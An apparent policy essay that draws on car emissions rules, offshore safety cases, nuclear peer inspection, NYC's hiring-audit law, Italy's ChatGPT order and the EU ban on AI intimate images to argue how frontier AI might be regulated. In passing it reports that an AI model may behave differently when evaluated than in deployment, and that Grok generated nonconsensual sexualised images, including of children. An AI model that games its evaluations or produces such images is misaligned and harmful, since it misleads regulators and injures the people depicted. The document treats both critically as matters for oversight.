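Congress was bolder about exhaust than about crash safety. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel (hydrocarbons) by model year 1975, with a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. No carmaker had a production car that could meet these limits, so the law was an example of what economists call technology forcing. Senator Edmund Muskie, who led the bill, argued that Congress should decide what public health required and leave the industry to find a way to achieve it.

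Iacocca, then at Ford, warned that the bill could stop car production after 1 January 1975. The limit was backed by heavy fines. A carmaker needed a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it could sell a model, and the fine for selling without one was up to $10,000 per car. For a million cars, the fine could reach $10 billion, which would have been enough to make even Larkfield comply.

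A penalty that could shut down the car industry is difficult to use. In 1972, the EPA refused to give carmakers an extra year to meet the limits. A federal appeals court sent the decision back in 1973, partly because it judged that wrongly refusing a delay could do more damage than wrongly granting one. The EPA then granted the delay, with weaker interim limits, and Congress and the agency postponed the full limits several more times. The hydrocarbon limit finally applied in 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit in 1981, with waivers for some models. Congress loosened the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile.

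The interim limits were still strict enough that carmakers fitted catalytic converters to most new American cars in 1975. In a converter, exhaust flows over a surface coated with metals such as platinum, which turn carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel into carbon dioxide and water. Lead ruins the coating, so the EPA made petrol stations sell unleaded fuel. A later version also reduced nitrogen oxide emissions.

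The industry's claim that the limits were impossible to meet was therefore wrong about the technology and partly right about the date. Such claims are hard for legislators to judge because they come from the people best placed to know. Competition helped. Honda showed in the early 1970s that a redesigned engine could meet the 1975 limits without a catalytic converter, which made it difficult for larger companies to keep saying that nobody could meet them.

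The law's effect is easier to see with catalytic converters than with airbags. A converter costs the buyer money and mostly benefits other people's health, so few customers would have asked for one. Without the mandate, carmakers would have had little reason to fit them.

### Volkswagen and the test on rollers

An emissions test has to be repeatable, so officials ran cars on rollers in a laboratory through a set pattern of speeds, which also made the test easy to recognise. Volkswagen put software in its diesel cars that used signals such as the position of the steering wheel to detect when a car was being tested. The emissions controls ran properly during the test, but the software turned them down on the road, where the cars gave off up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

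American regulators approved these cars for years, although in 1998 they had caught several makers of lorry engines using a similar trick. Outsiders exposed Volkswagen, and they weren't looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, expected American diesels to be clean and wanted to use them as an example for Europe. It paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive three cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. The two Volkswagens were far over the limit, while the BMW mostly met it.

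The group published the results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and offered a recall, but California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found they still polluted too much. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after officials made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesels. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to crimes in the United States, and the scandal cost it more than €30 billion in fines, buybacks and compensation.

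The threat of a very large penalty failed to deter the fraud, presumably because the people responsible didn't expect to be caught. Once there was evidence, regulators got a confession fairly quickly because they could refuse a certificate. Europe responded by adding road tests to its approval process in 2017.

### What carries over to frontier AI

Officials could measure the harm from car exhaust with a repeatable test, engineers could develop a fix, and regulators had the power to stop sales. Frontier AI meets these conditions only in part.

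Measurement is the weakest, because the worst AI harms are too rare to count usefully. Congress avoided a similar problem with exhaust by limiting grams per mile instead of counting lung disease, and an AI law could likewise limit how often a model gives dangerous help in a standard test. But chemists could measure what came out of a tailpipe and doctors had a fair idea of what it did to people, whereas nobody knows how many real attacks would follow from a given failure rate in an AI test. NHTSA's airbag forecast was more than three times too high, even though the agency had crash dummies and well-understood physics.

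Officials can repeat an AI test easily enough, but the Volkswagen problem, a product that behaves differently when tested, is arguably worse with AI. Volkswagen's engineers had to write the cheating software deliberately, whereas a model can behave differently in an evaluation without anyone at the company intending it. Secretly testing the public version of a model is the closest equivalent to testing a car on the road. A developer may also change its model the week after approval, whereas a car stays much the same.

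AI laws differ in whether they let regulators stop sales. California can fine a developer under SB 53 but cannot use that law to block a release, while the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission tell a company to withdraw a model. In one way stopping AI is easier than stopping cars, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off for everyone the same day, whereas NHTSA had to wait decades for old cars to wear out. Once a developer has published a model's weights, however, a recall cannot retrieve the copies. Regulators would also face the same difficulty as the EPA in 1973, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and many customers depend on each.

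Whether a fix is within reach depends on the risk. No known training method reliably stops a determined user from getting harmful answers. A deadline like the one set in 1970 would be risky here, because attackers adapt to each new defence, a problem carmakers did not face with exhaust gas. Protecting a model's weights from theft is more like fitting a catalytic converter, because banks and armed forces already restrict who can copy valuable files, keep logs and hire people to try to break in. A law could set a minimum for each of these measures. This would be a product standard for the developer's computers, and an inspector could check it without judging how dangerous the model is.

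## Rules that made companies write and follow their own safety plans

An inspector can check who can copy a model's weights, but many of a frontier developer's measures against severe risks are too new and varied for a fixed standard. The frontier AI laws therefore rely mainly on management-based rules, which require each company to write and follow its own plan, called a safety framework. Governments have used such rules for decades on oil platforms, chemical works, meat plants and military aircraft. Some of the plans led to expensive repairs. Others went unused, and one described an aircraft as safe less than two years before it caught fire in the air and killed everyone on board.

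### When regulators leave the planning to companies

Regulators tend to choose this kind of rule when hazards differ from site to site. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer describe an American rule on chemical accidents that covers more than 25,000 facilities, from oil companies to public sewage works. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote a safety rule for fruit juice, it noted that no two processors use the same ingredients and methods in identical buildings.

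A company usually knows its own plant better than an inspector does, but it can also keep quiet about what it knows, or avoid finding out. Larkfield, in the earlier example, had to decide whether to carry out a plan it had already made. Before that, a company has to decide whether to study its risks at all. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, it does so only if

E(M) − C > −P₁,

where C is the cost of the study, E(M) is the gain the company expects from acting on the results, and P₁ is the expected penalty for not planning.

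Suppose a factory sees a 10% chance that a study will uncover a change worth $1 million. E(M) is then $100,000, and the factory will pay for any study that costs less than that, with no law at all. Now the government makes companies act on whatever they find, and there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal a repair that costs the factory $2 million. The expected gain becomes

0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000,

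so the factory stops looking. A duty to act on bad news gives a company a reason not to search for it. The law therefore has to require the search as well, and somebody has to judge whether the company searched properly. An AI developer that must hold back any model that fails a test has the same reason to pick an easy test.

A legal duty to plan is enough on its own only when a company would profit from what it finds but would never have looked unless the law required it.

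### Massachusetts and the plans that paid for themselves

Under Massachusetts's 1989 Toxics Use Reduction Act, companies that use large amounts of toxic chemicals must trace where the chemicals go, look for ways to use less, and have a state-authorised planner certify the resulting plan. They don't have to follow the plan, and the public can't read it.

Coglianese and Lazer cite a survey in which about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects in their plans, which suggests that compliance was often more than symbolic. Acushnet, a manufacturer described in CommonWealth Beacon's *Chemical Reaction*, used to spend $20,000 a year on a toxic solvent for cleaning oil off metal rings. It switched to a water-based cleaner that cost less and worked just as well. The company had committed to greener planning before the law, but its environmental director said the law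 "took us to the next level". A 1997 evaluation of the programme found that companies reported $88.2 million in savings, against $49.4 million in costs.

The state also claimed some credit for an 87% fall in toxic emissions in the 1990s. It is hard to tell how much of that fall the law caused, because several other New England states without a comparable law also did better than the national average.

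Bennear (2007) made a better comparison in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, using data on about 31,000 manufacturing plants across the country. Releases fell faster in the 14 states that had passed planning laws, including Massachusetts, and plants there were also more likely to cut pollution at its source. The extra reduction in releases was about 30%, but it lasted only about six years.

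The effect may have faded because plants used up the cheap changes, because plants elsewhere caught up, or because managers started copying out the previous plan. The first explanation would fit the model well, since a law that relies on savings should stop working when the savings run out. An evaluation of these laws in their third year would have been much more favorable than one in their tenth.

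### Can anyone trust the pollution figures?

Bennear's figures come from the Toxics Release Inventory, a national disclosure rule that Congress passed in 1986, after the Bhopal disaster. Factories above a certain size must report how much of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the results.

Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by about 46% between 1988 and 1999, although the rule set no limits. Investors seem to have helped. When the EPA published the first figures in 1989, the share prices of companies with large releases dropped, and later research found that the companies whose shares fell most went on to report larger cuts in releases.

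Pollution may have fallen less than the reports show. Factories are allowed to estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a new estimation method can lower the reported figure without reducing pollution. A plant whose chemical use falls just below the reporting threshold also drops out of the data, even though it still pollutes. Bennear later estimated that this could explain up to 40% of the reported fall in Massachusetts. Other researchers compared the reports with readings from air monitors and found that, for some chemicals, the air had improved much less than the reports implied.

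These errors matter less for Bennear's comparison than for the national total, because plants with and without planning laws reported under the same rules. They would still distort her results if writing a plan prompted a plant to recalculate its releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer supervision can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A rise after inspectors arrive may only mean that companies have started to report honestly.

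### Piper Alpha and the offshore safety case

Toxic waste often costs a company money, so a planning law can appeal to its self-interest. That appeal is weaker for preventing a rare explosion, because the company pays for the precautions every year and will probably never see the benefit.

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. The night shift didn't know this. When another pump failed, they started the one with the missing valve, and fuel leaked out and exploded. The fire killed 165 workers and two rescuers, according to *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases* (Pape, 1992).

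Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. Drilling Contractor's *Drilling Ahead* quotes him on the management failures he found, including a maintenance permit system that staff often ignored and the lack of any procedure for handing over between shifts. Britain already had detailed offshore rules, but companies could obey them without studying the dangers of their own platforms. The energy department was responsible for both oil production and safety, which some people saw as a conflict of interest, according to Energy Voice. Cullen made 106 recommendations, including that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, take over offshore safety and that every installation have a safety case.

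A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. (Some researchers now propose safety cases for AI training runs.) Under regulations passed in 1992, each operator had to describe its major hazards and show that it had an adequate safety management system and had cut the risk to workers to the lowest level reasonably practicable. HSE specialists examined each case. After 30 November 1995, nobody could legally operate an installation unless HSE had accepted its safety case.

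HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports that all 216 safety cases for existing installations arrived by the 1993 deadline. By March 1995, HSE had sent operators 13 notes about problems they had to solve before it would accept a case, and 575 about problems that might lead it to refuse one. In a small sample of these notes, only about 10% led to a tangible improvement, such as new equipment. Operators resolved another 45% by clarifying their arguments and the rest by sending more information.

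So most of the correspondence improved the documents. But if the sample was typical, 10% still means nearly 60 changes to equipment or management, at a point when HSE had finished with fewer than half of the cases. The changes HSE lists as major cost between about £10,000 and £8 million each. Operators may also have fixed problems before submitting their documents, because they knew an expert would read them. HSE couldn't measure this effect, but thinks it may have been at least as large as the direct one.

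The evaluation's most favorable figure is that planned repairs across 13 installations would cut the expected number of deaths from 4 a year to 1.19. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of that reduction. The operators made these calculations themselves, about work they had not necessarily finished, so the figures are evidence of what the plans contained rather than of any change in harm.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the regulations. Of 21 companies in a survey of managers, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and ten of the other 12 gave more credit to Cullen's report. HSE admits that some companies acted early because they expected the regulations. The industry spent an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion on safety cases by the end of 1995, and sceptics complained of too much paperwork.

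### Did the leaks stop?

The best data on later years concern near misses, specifically oil and gas leaks of the kind that started the fire on Piper Alpha. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, found that leaks fell by 3.2% a year between 1995 and 2011, or about 40% in total, after allowing for the age, type and location of the installation. They credit both the companies and the regulator.

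The finding is fragile. Allowing for the oil price as well shrinks the decline to 0.8% a year, which could easily be chance. Adding production turns it into a slight and equally uncertain rise. The study also had no comparison group, and its data start after the regulations came in, so it can't show what happened at the time of the change.

Their year-by-year estimates show that leaks hardly changed until 2005, then dropped to about 40% below the 1995 level by 2008. The estimate for 2011 is nearly five times the 1995 level, which looks like an error, since Energy Voice reports just over 100 leaks that year, against more than 300 at the peak in 1994. By 2005 the operators had had accepted safety cases for a decade, but HSE had only begun its campaign to inspect how well companies maintained their safety equipment in 2004. The campaign covered nearly 100 installations and found many in poor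 condition. The timing doesn't prove that the inspections caused the drop, but it suggests that they may have done more to reduce leaks than the safety cases had.

Britain has had no platform fire on the scale of Piper Alpha since 1988, but this is limited evidence that safety cases prevent such disasters. The country had one in about 21 years of offshore production before it required safety cases. At the same underlying rate, it would still have had about a one in six chance of going the next 38 years without another.

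Figures from related industries count against any claim that this style of regulation has obviously made major accidents rarer, though they don't test the British offshore rules. Hart Energy, a trade publisher, describes European and American accident databases in which major accidents remained about as frequent and as severe as before. It also cites an insurance broker's study of property claims in the oil and chemical industries, which found no clear reduction after 1994.

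On balance, the safety case probably got some dangerous old platforms repaired. Whether it prevented another disaster is unknown.

### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

American nuclear companies went further and set up a body through which they inspected each other's plants. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The accident released little radiation and caused no confirmed deaths.

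A similar valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there had made the same mistake before correcting it, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. A presidential commission concluded that the industry and its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had come to confuse obeying a huge set of rules with being safe.

The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year, and every company with a nuclear plant joined. Roughly every two years, an INPO team spends a couple of weeks at each plant watching the staff work, and then grades the plant. Some team members work at other nuclear plants, so they know what bad practice looks like and where people hide it. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but it has shown the grades to chief executives at its annual meeting, so a manager with a poor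 grade has to sit among colleagues who know about it.

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees, a scholar of regulation, explained why this worked. Another meltdown anywhere in the country could have turned the public and the NRC against every plant, so each company had a strong interest in how the worst company behaved. The companies also had little to lose by being open, since they sold electricity in separate territories and didn't compete for customers. Plants with better grades also paid lower insurance premiums.

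INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the owner's board that senior management was to blame, and the company's president and chairman left soon afterwards. Peer pressure seems to have worked best when backed by a regulator with the power to close the plant.

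Plants became much more reliable. A typical reactor had several unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. American plants produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the NRC also tightened its rules, staff gained experience, and owners lost money on every unplanned shutdown. Every American plant belonged to INPO, so there were no American plants outside it for comparison.

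Critics object that the new rules made nuclear power too expensive. After the accident, the NRC required extra equipment, more training and redesigned control rooms, and companies had to alter half-built reactors. Some reactors ended up costing several times their original budget. But costs had been rising steeply for years before the accident, and high interest rates made every delay more expensive, so the accident and the rules that followed explain only part of the increase.

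The objection is more serious if the alternative to nuclear power was coal, which harms people even when nothing goes wrong. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority closed two nuclear plants because of safety problems, and coal plants generated much of the replacement electricity. The economist Edson Severnini later found that babies weighed less at birth in the places where pollution rose most. A safety rule can lead to more deaths if people switch to something more dangerous because of it. This argument applies mainly to the NRC's construction rules, since INPO's inspections were cheap by comparison.

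Both bodies could still miss a serious problem. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving less than a centimetre of lining to hold back the cooling water. The NRC had considered ordering the plant to close for an inspection by the end of 2001, but let it run until February. The agency's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's finances had influenced this decision.

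AI developers could set up their own INPO, and an accident at one would probably bring stricter rules for all. But they compete for the same customers and guard their methods, so letting a rival's engineers inspect their work would be much riskier for them than it was for power companies.

### The Nimrod safety case

The Royal Air Force had flown the Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, for over 30 years when the Ministry of Defence arranged a safety case for it. BAE Systems wrote the safety case with the ministry's Nimrod team, and another company, QinetiQ, acted as independent adviser. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died.

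Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated for the government, and his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the safety case "lamentable". The safety case missed obvious risks. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", yet presented the work as complete, and QinetiQ supported it without checking it properly.

The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for so long, so filling in the safety case became a box-ticking exercise, according to the extracts in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Haddon-Cave found similar faults in many of the ministry's other safety cases. The ministry routinely paid consultants to write them, and some of the consultants may never have seen the kind of aircraft or vehicle they were writing about.

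Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and Safety Cases*, describes the result as a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of actual safety. His complaints include excessive length, obscure language, audits that looked only at process, and too little input from the people who operated the equipment. A long document can be worse than none if it reassures people who would otherwise have inspected the aircraft.

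Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases". The name matters because people who have to show that an aircraft is safe will look for evidence that it is, and they are more likely to find a hazard like the hot pipe if they have to list the risks instead. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations and set up an independent authority for military aircraft.

### Walruses in the Gulf of Mexico

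Since 1990, American law has required companies that drill offshore to have a plan for dealing with a large oil spill. The Minerals Management Service, the federal agency that oversaw offshore drilling, approved BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico in 2009.

On 20 April 2010 a blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP. Eleven workers died and oil poured into the sea for 87 days. BP's oil spill response plan named walruses and sea otters among the animals to protect, although neither lives in the Gulf. It also listed a wildlife expert who had died in 2005.

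Four other large oil companies had much the same plan. At a congressional hearing that June, Representative Edward Markey said that the text of the five plans was about 90% identical. The same contractor had helped write all five. Three of the other four also mentioned walruses, and two gave a telephone number for the same dead expert.

The errors about capacity in BP's plan were worse than the mention of walruses, which made the headlines. BP claimed that its contractors could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day. The well leaked at most about 60,000 barrels a day, yet skimming boats collected only about 3% of the total.

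A better cleanup plan would not have prevented the explosion, and it might not have helped much with a spill that size. But anyone at BP or the agency who knew the Gulf would have noticed the walruses in the plan, so either nobody qualified read it carefully, or somebody did and it made no difference.

### Readers, visits and the power to refuse

From the late 1990s, the US Department of Agriculture made each meat plant write and follow its own plan for controlling bacteria. The department already had inspectors in every plant, but they were trained to examine carcasses by sight and smell. Coglianese and Lazer report that the inspectors could check whether staff followed the plan but not whether the plan was any good.

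Specialists reviewed 47 of the plants in depth and found significant violations in 44. In 42 of these, the company had not fully analysed its own hazards. Officials in two of the largest inspection offices said they would need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas.

The FDA visited fish processors only once a year. During about half of the visits, the production line the inspector had come to see wasn't running, so the inspector read the paperwork instead. After three years, most processors still had safety plans that broke the rule.

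Even so, salmonella contamination fell by between 10% and 60%, depending on the type of meat. One likely reason is that, besides requiring plans, the department tested for salmonella and set limits, so a plant with a well-written plan could still fail. Any regulator that can measure at least part of the harm can do the same.

A regulator's power to refuse a plan matters less than its willingness to use that power. The Minerals Management Service could have rejected BP's plan, and the NRC could have closed Davis-Besse in 2001, but neither did. HSE's threat to refuse was more believable, partly because HSE had a fixed deadline and no responsibility for oil production. The Minerals Management Service, by contrast, collected billions of dollars a year from the companies it regulated. The ministry that approved the Nimrod's safety case also needed the aircraft in Afghanistan.

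Massachusetts got results for several years without making anyone follow a plan, but its companies were mostly looking for changes that would save them money. A frontier developer that delays a model to fix its safeguards gives up sales, so its position is closer to that of the owner of an old oil platform. When following a plan loses the company money, a regulator needs to read the plan, visit the company and be prepared to reject it.

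Reviewing safety plans should be easier for AI than it was for meat or oil in one respect, because there are few frontier developers. HSE had to read 216 safety cases, and the Department of Agriculture oversaw thousands of plants, but a small team could read every AI safety framework closely. Hiring that team would be harder, since many of the people who could spot a provision that doesn't fit the system it covers already work for the developers.

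## The first rules on AI products: hiring audits, ChatGPT in Italy and intimate deepfakes

Legal duties on everyday AI products have had longer to work than the frontier laws. Outsiders can also use some of these products, which makes it easier to tell whether the product changed or only the paperwork. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority got visible changes to ChatGPT within a month. After more than three years, the main visible result of New York City's law on hiring software is a small number of audit reports.

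### The audit duty in New York

Many employers use software to score or filter job applicants. The software can favour one group without anyone intending it, for example because it learned from a company's past hiring. New York City passed a disclosure rule aimed at this problem, Local Law 144, in 2021 and began to enforce it in July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

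The main number in each audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is

0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination (the four-fifths rule), but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose tool scores 0.5 can publish that figure and keep using the tool. The city's guidance confirms that employers need not act on an audit's result, as National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes. Other discrimination laws still apply, so a bad result could help a rejected applicant sue, which gives the employer a good reason not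 to disclose it.

### Employers who decide the law doesn't cover them

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool counts if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Two employers can therefore use the same software but only one will have to publish an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Applicants can't check those descriptions.

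For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents in the autumn of 2023. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

About 95% of the employers had no audit, but the data can't show how many of them broke the law. An employer with no audit might not use such software, might have decided that its software falls outside the definition, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them.

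The search had other limits. It took place only a few months after the law took effect, and the students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice an employer sent to applicants later. But a longer search by Gerchick and her co-authors did not find many more audits. By November 2024, they had found 44 reports, some posted by software vendors, and audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) still describes the law's effect as limited because employers decide whether it covers them.

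Some employers did change how they hire. One told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but not for New York City jobs. Others avoided the tools altogether even though nobody was enforcing the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). These changes benefit applicants only if the people who replaced the software are fairer than it was, and Local Law 144 does not require employers to audit their human recruiters.

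### What the published audits leave out

Even a published audit may reveal little about how an employer's tool treats applicants. The 44 reports contained 116 separate audits, and 53% of these had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier study's finding that nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, because it counts audits rather than ratios. Each audit contains many ratios, and a single one below 0.8 places the audit in the 53%.

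Published audits probably show better results than the full set of audits would. In a companion study to *Null Compliance*, auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. They also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths threshold. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8. It may have stopped using the tool in New York, but it did not reply when the researchers asked.

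Missing data make the ratios less reliable still. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Suppose that, in the example above, there were another 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, it would have selected 40 of 150 women. If it advanced all 50, it would have selected 90 of 150. Their selection rate could therefore be anywhere between

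40/150 = 0.27 and 90/150 = 0.60.

Dividing by the men's rate of 0.5 gives an impact ratio between 0.53 and 1.2, so a tool with a reported ratio of 0.8 could be seriously biased against women or could favor them. When Gerchick and her colleagues did this calculation for real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The calculation assumes that all the missing applicants belong to one group, which they admit is extreme. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure would be 28%.

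The law also lets auditors combine data from different jobs and employers, which can hide bias. For example, a tool might advance 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for engineering jobs, and the reverse for nursing jobs. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.6. Across both jobs, however, the tool advances 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, for a perfect ratio of 1. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* criticises the city's guidance for ignoring this difference between separate and combined ratios.

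A few audits produced the paperwork the law requires but barely tested the tool, so they showed almost nothing about what happens to job applicants. The law permits artificial test data when there is too little real data, and some auditors used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores.

### A regulator that waited for complaints

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) relied mostly on complaints to find violations, but applicants can't complain if they don't know that software rejected them. Those who did suspect something had trouble reaching the department. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and had staff make test calls to the city's hotline. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*,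 by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one caller was told to send the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Because all 32 companies had posted an audit, this kind of review could not have caught employers that published nothing.

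The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Citing limited resources, it refused to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. It also said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is weak reassurance because it had hardly looked for any. The Comptroller concluded that the department could investigate on its own initiative, although Wright and colleagues had believed the law gave it no power to do so. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement, but their account of the main findings matches DLA Piper's.

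A lack of resources is becoming a weaker excuse for the department. The city's new mayor has expanded it, and in September 2026 it announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). The department also won a $131.5 million settlement from DoorDash over delivery workers' pay. If it assigns some of the new division's staff to hiring software, Local Law 144 will get a much better test than it has had so far.

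### ChatGPT disappears from Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, four months after its launch. It used the EU's general privacy law, the GDPR, because there was no AI Act yet. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train its models, and had not told people about the collection. ChatGPT also gave false information about real people, and nothing stopped young children from using it. Ten days before the Garante acted, a software fault had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details.

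The Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy while it investigated, and OpenAI blocked Italian users. On 11 April the Garante published conditions for lifting the order, most of them due by 30 April. ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

OpenAI had made several changes by then:

- It published a fuller explanation of how it used personal data for training.
- It gave people in Europe a form to object to that use, including people who had never used ChatGPT.
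- Users could turn off their chat history, which also kept new conversations out of training.
- Italian users had to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent.

The explanation was a document, but the other three changes affected what people could do with the service. The age check is the clearest evidence that the order had an effect, because OpenAI introduced it for Italian users just after the Garante demanded it. The chat history setting is harder to attribute to Italy alone, because OpenAI offered it worldwide and announced a version of ChatGPT for businesses at the same time. Companies had their own reasons to keep confidential conversations out of training.

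OpenAI did much less about the hardest problems. It offered to delete false information about people but said it was technically unable to correct the errors. It kept training on personal data and changed the legal justification to "legitimate interest", a ground in the GDPR that does not require consent. A child could get past the age check with a click. The Garante had asked for a stronger system but had given OpenAI until that September to introduce it.

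The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the shutdown also reduced the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, by about half in the first two working days, after which it recovered. Use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose, which may explain some of the recovery.

In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy for the period. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 while it considered OpenAI's appeal, and reportedly annulled it a year later. OpenAI had made its main changes 20 months before the fine, so the fine can't have caused them. The threat of a fine may have helped, but losing its users in Italy was a more immediate problem.

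### A ban on making intimate images

In late December 2025, people on the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, and some showed children. In January xAI restricted image generation to paying subscribers, then said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. When Reuters reporters tested Grok after the new restrictions, it still sometimes made sexualised pictures of people, even when the reporters said those people had not consented.

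The EU then amended its AI Act to ban AI systems that generate sexually explicit or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applied from 2 December 2026 and covers selling, providing or using such systems in the EU. The Brussels Times (2026) reports that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement, and individuals can complain to them or go directly to court.

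On the first day, the Commission sent questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked how they kept "nudification" apps, which make clothed people look naked, from spreading through their services, and how they stopped users, including children, from downloading illegal ones. The Commission made these requests under the Digital Services Act, so they are not yet an example of the AI Act's ban being enforced. They could still be a sensible way to serve the ban's purpose, because the apps come from many small developers who may be hard to trace, but most people find them through a few large companies.

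It is too early to report results because the ban is only weeks old, and the Commission's guidelines on how to apply it are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027. The ban is easier to apply to an app that advertises undressing than to a general image editor that usually refuses such requests but sometimes fails to. Grok was closer to the second kind.

Researchers could learn a lot by recording which undressing apps are available now and which remain in six months. They should also test whether general image tools refuse the same set of requests, because removing an app from a store doesn't stop someone from running an image model on a home computer. Any comparison should start before January 2026, since xAI was already changing Grok long before the ban applied.

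### The AI Act on Hugging Face

The AI Act's wider duties have so far had little visible effect on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models and data. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched more than 4.2 million "cards", the pages that describe each model, dataset or application on the site. They found 1,394 relevant mentions of the Act, or 0.033% of the cards.

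About 81% of those cards include a short statement that the project complies or that someone, often the user, is responsible for complying. The statements rarely explain how the developer has complied, so readers usually can't tell whether the claim is true. A few developers argue that the Act doesn't apply to them. One claimed an exemption because its model was trained with too little computing power. That developer treated a figure from non-binding guidelines as if it were part of the law.

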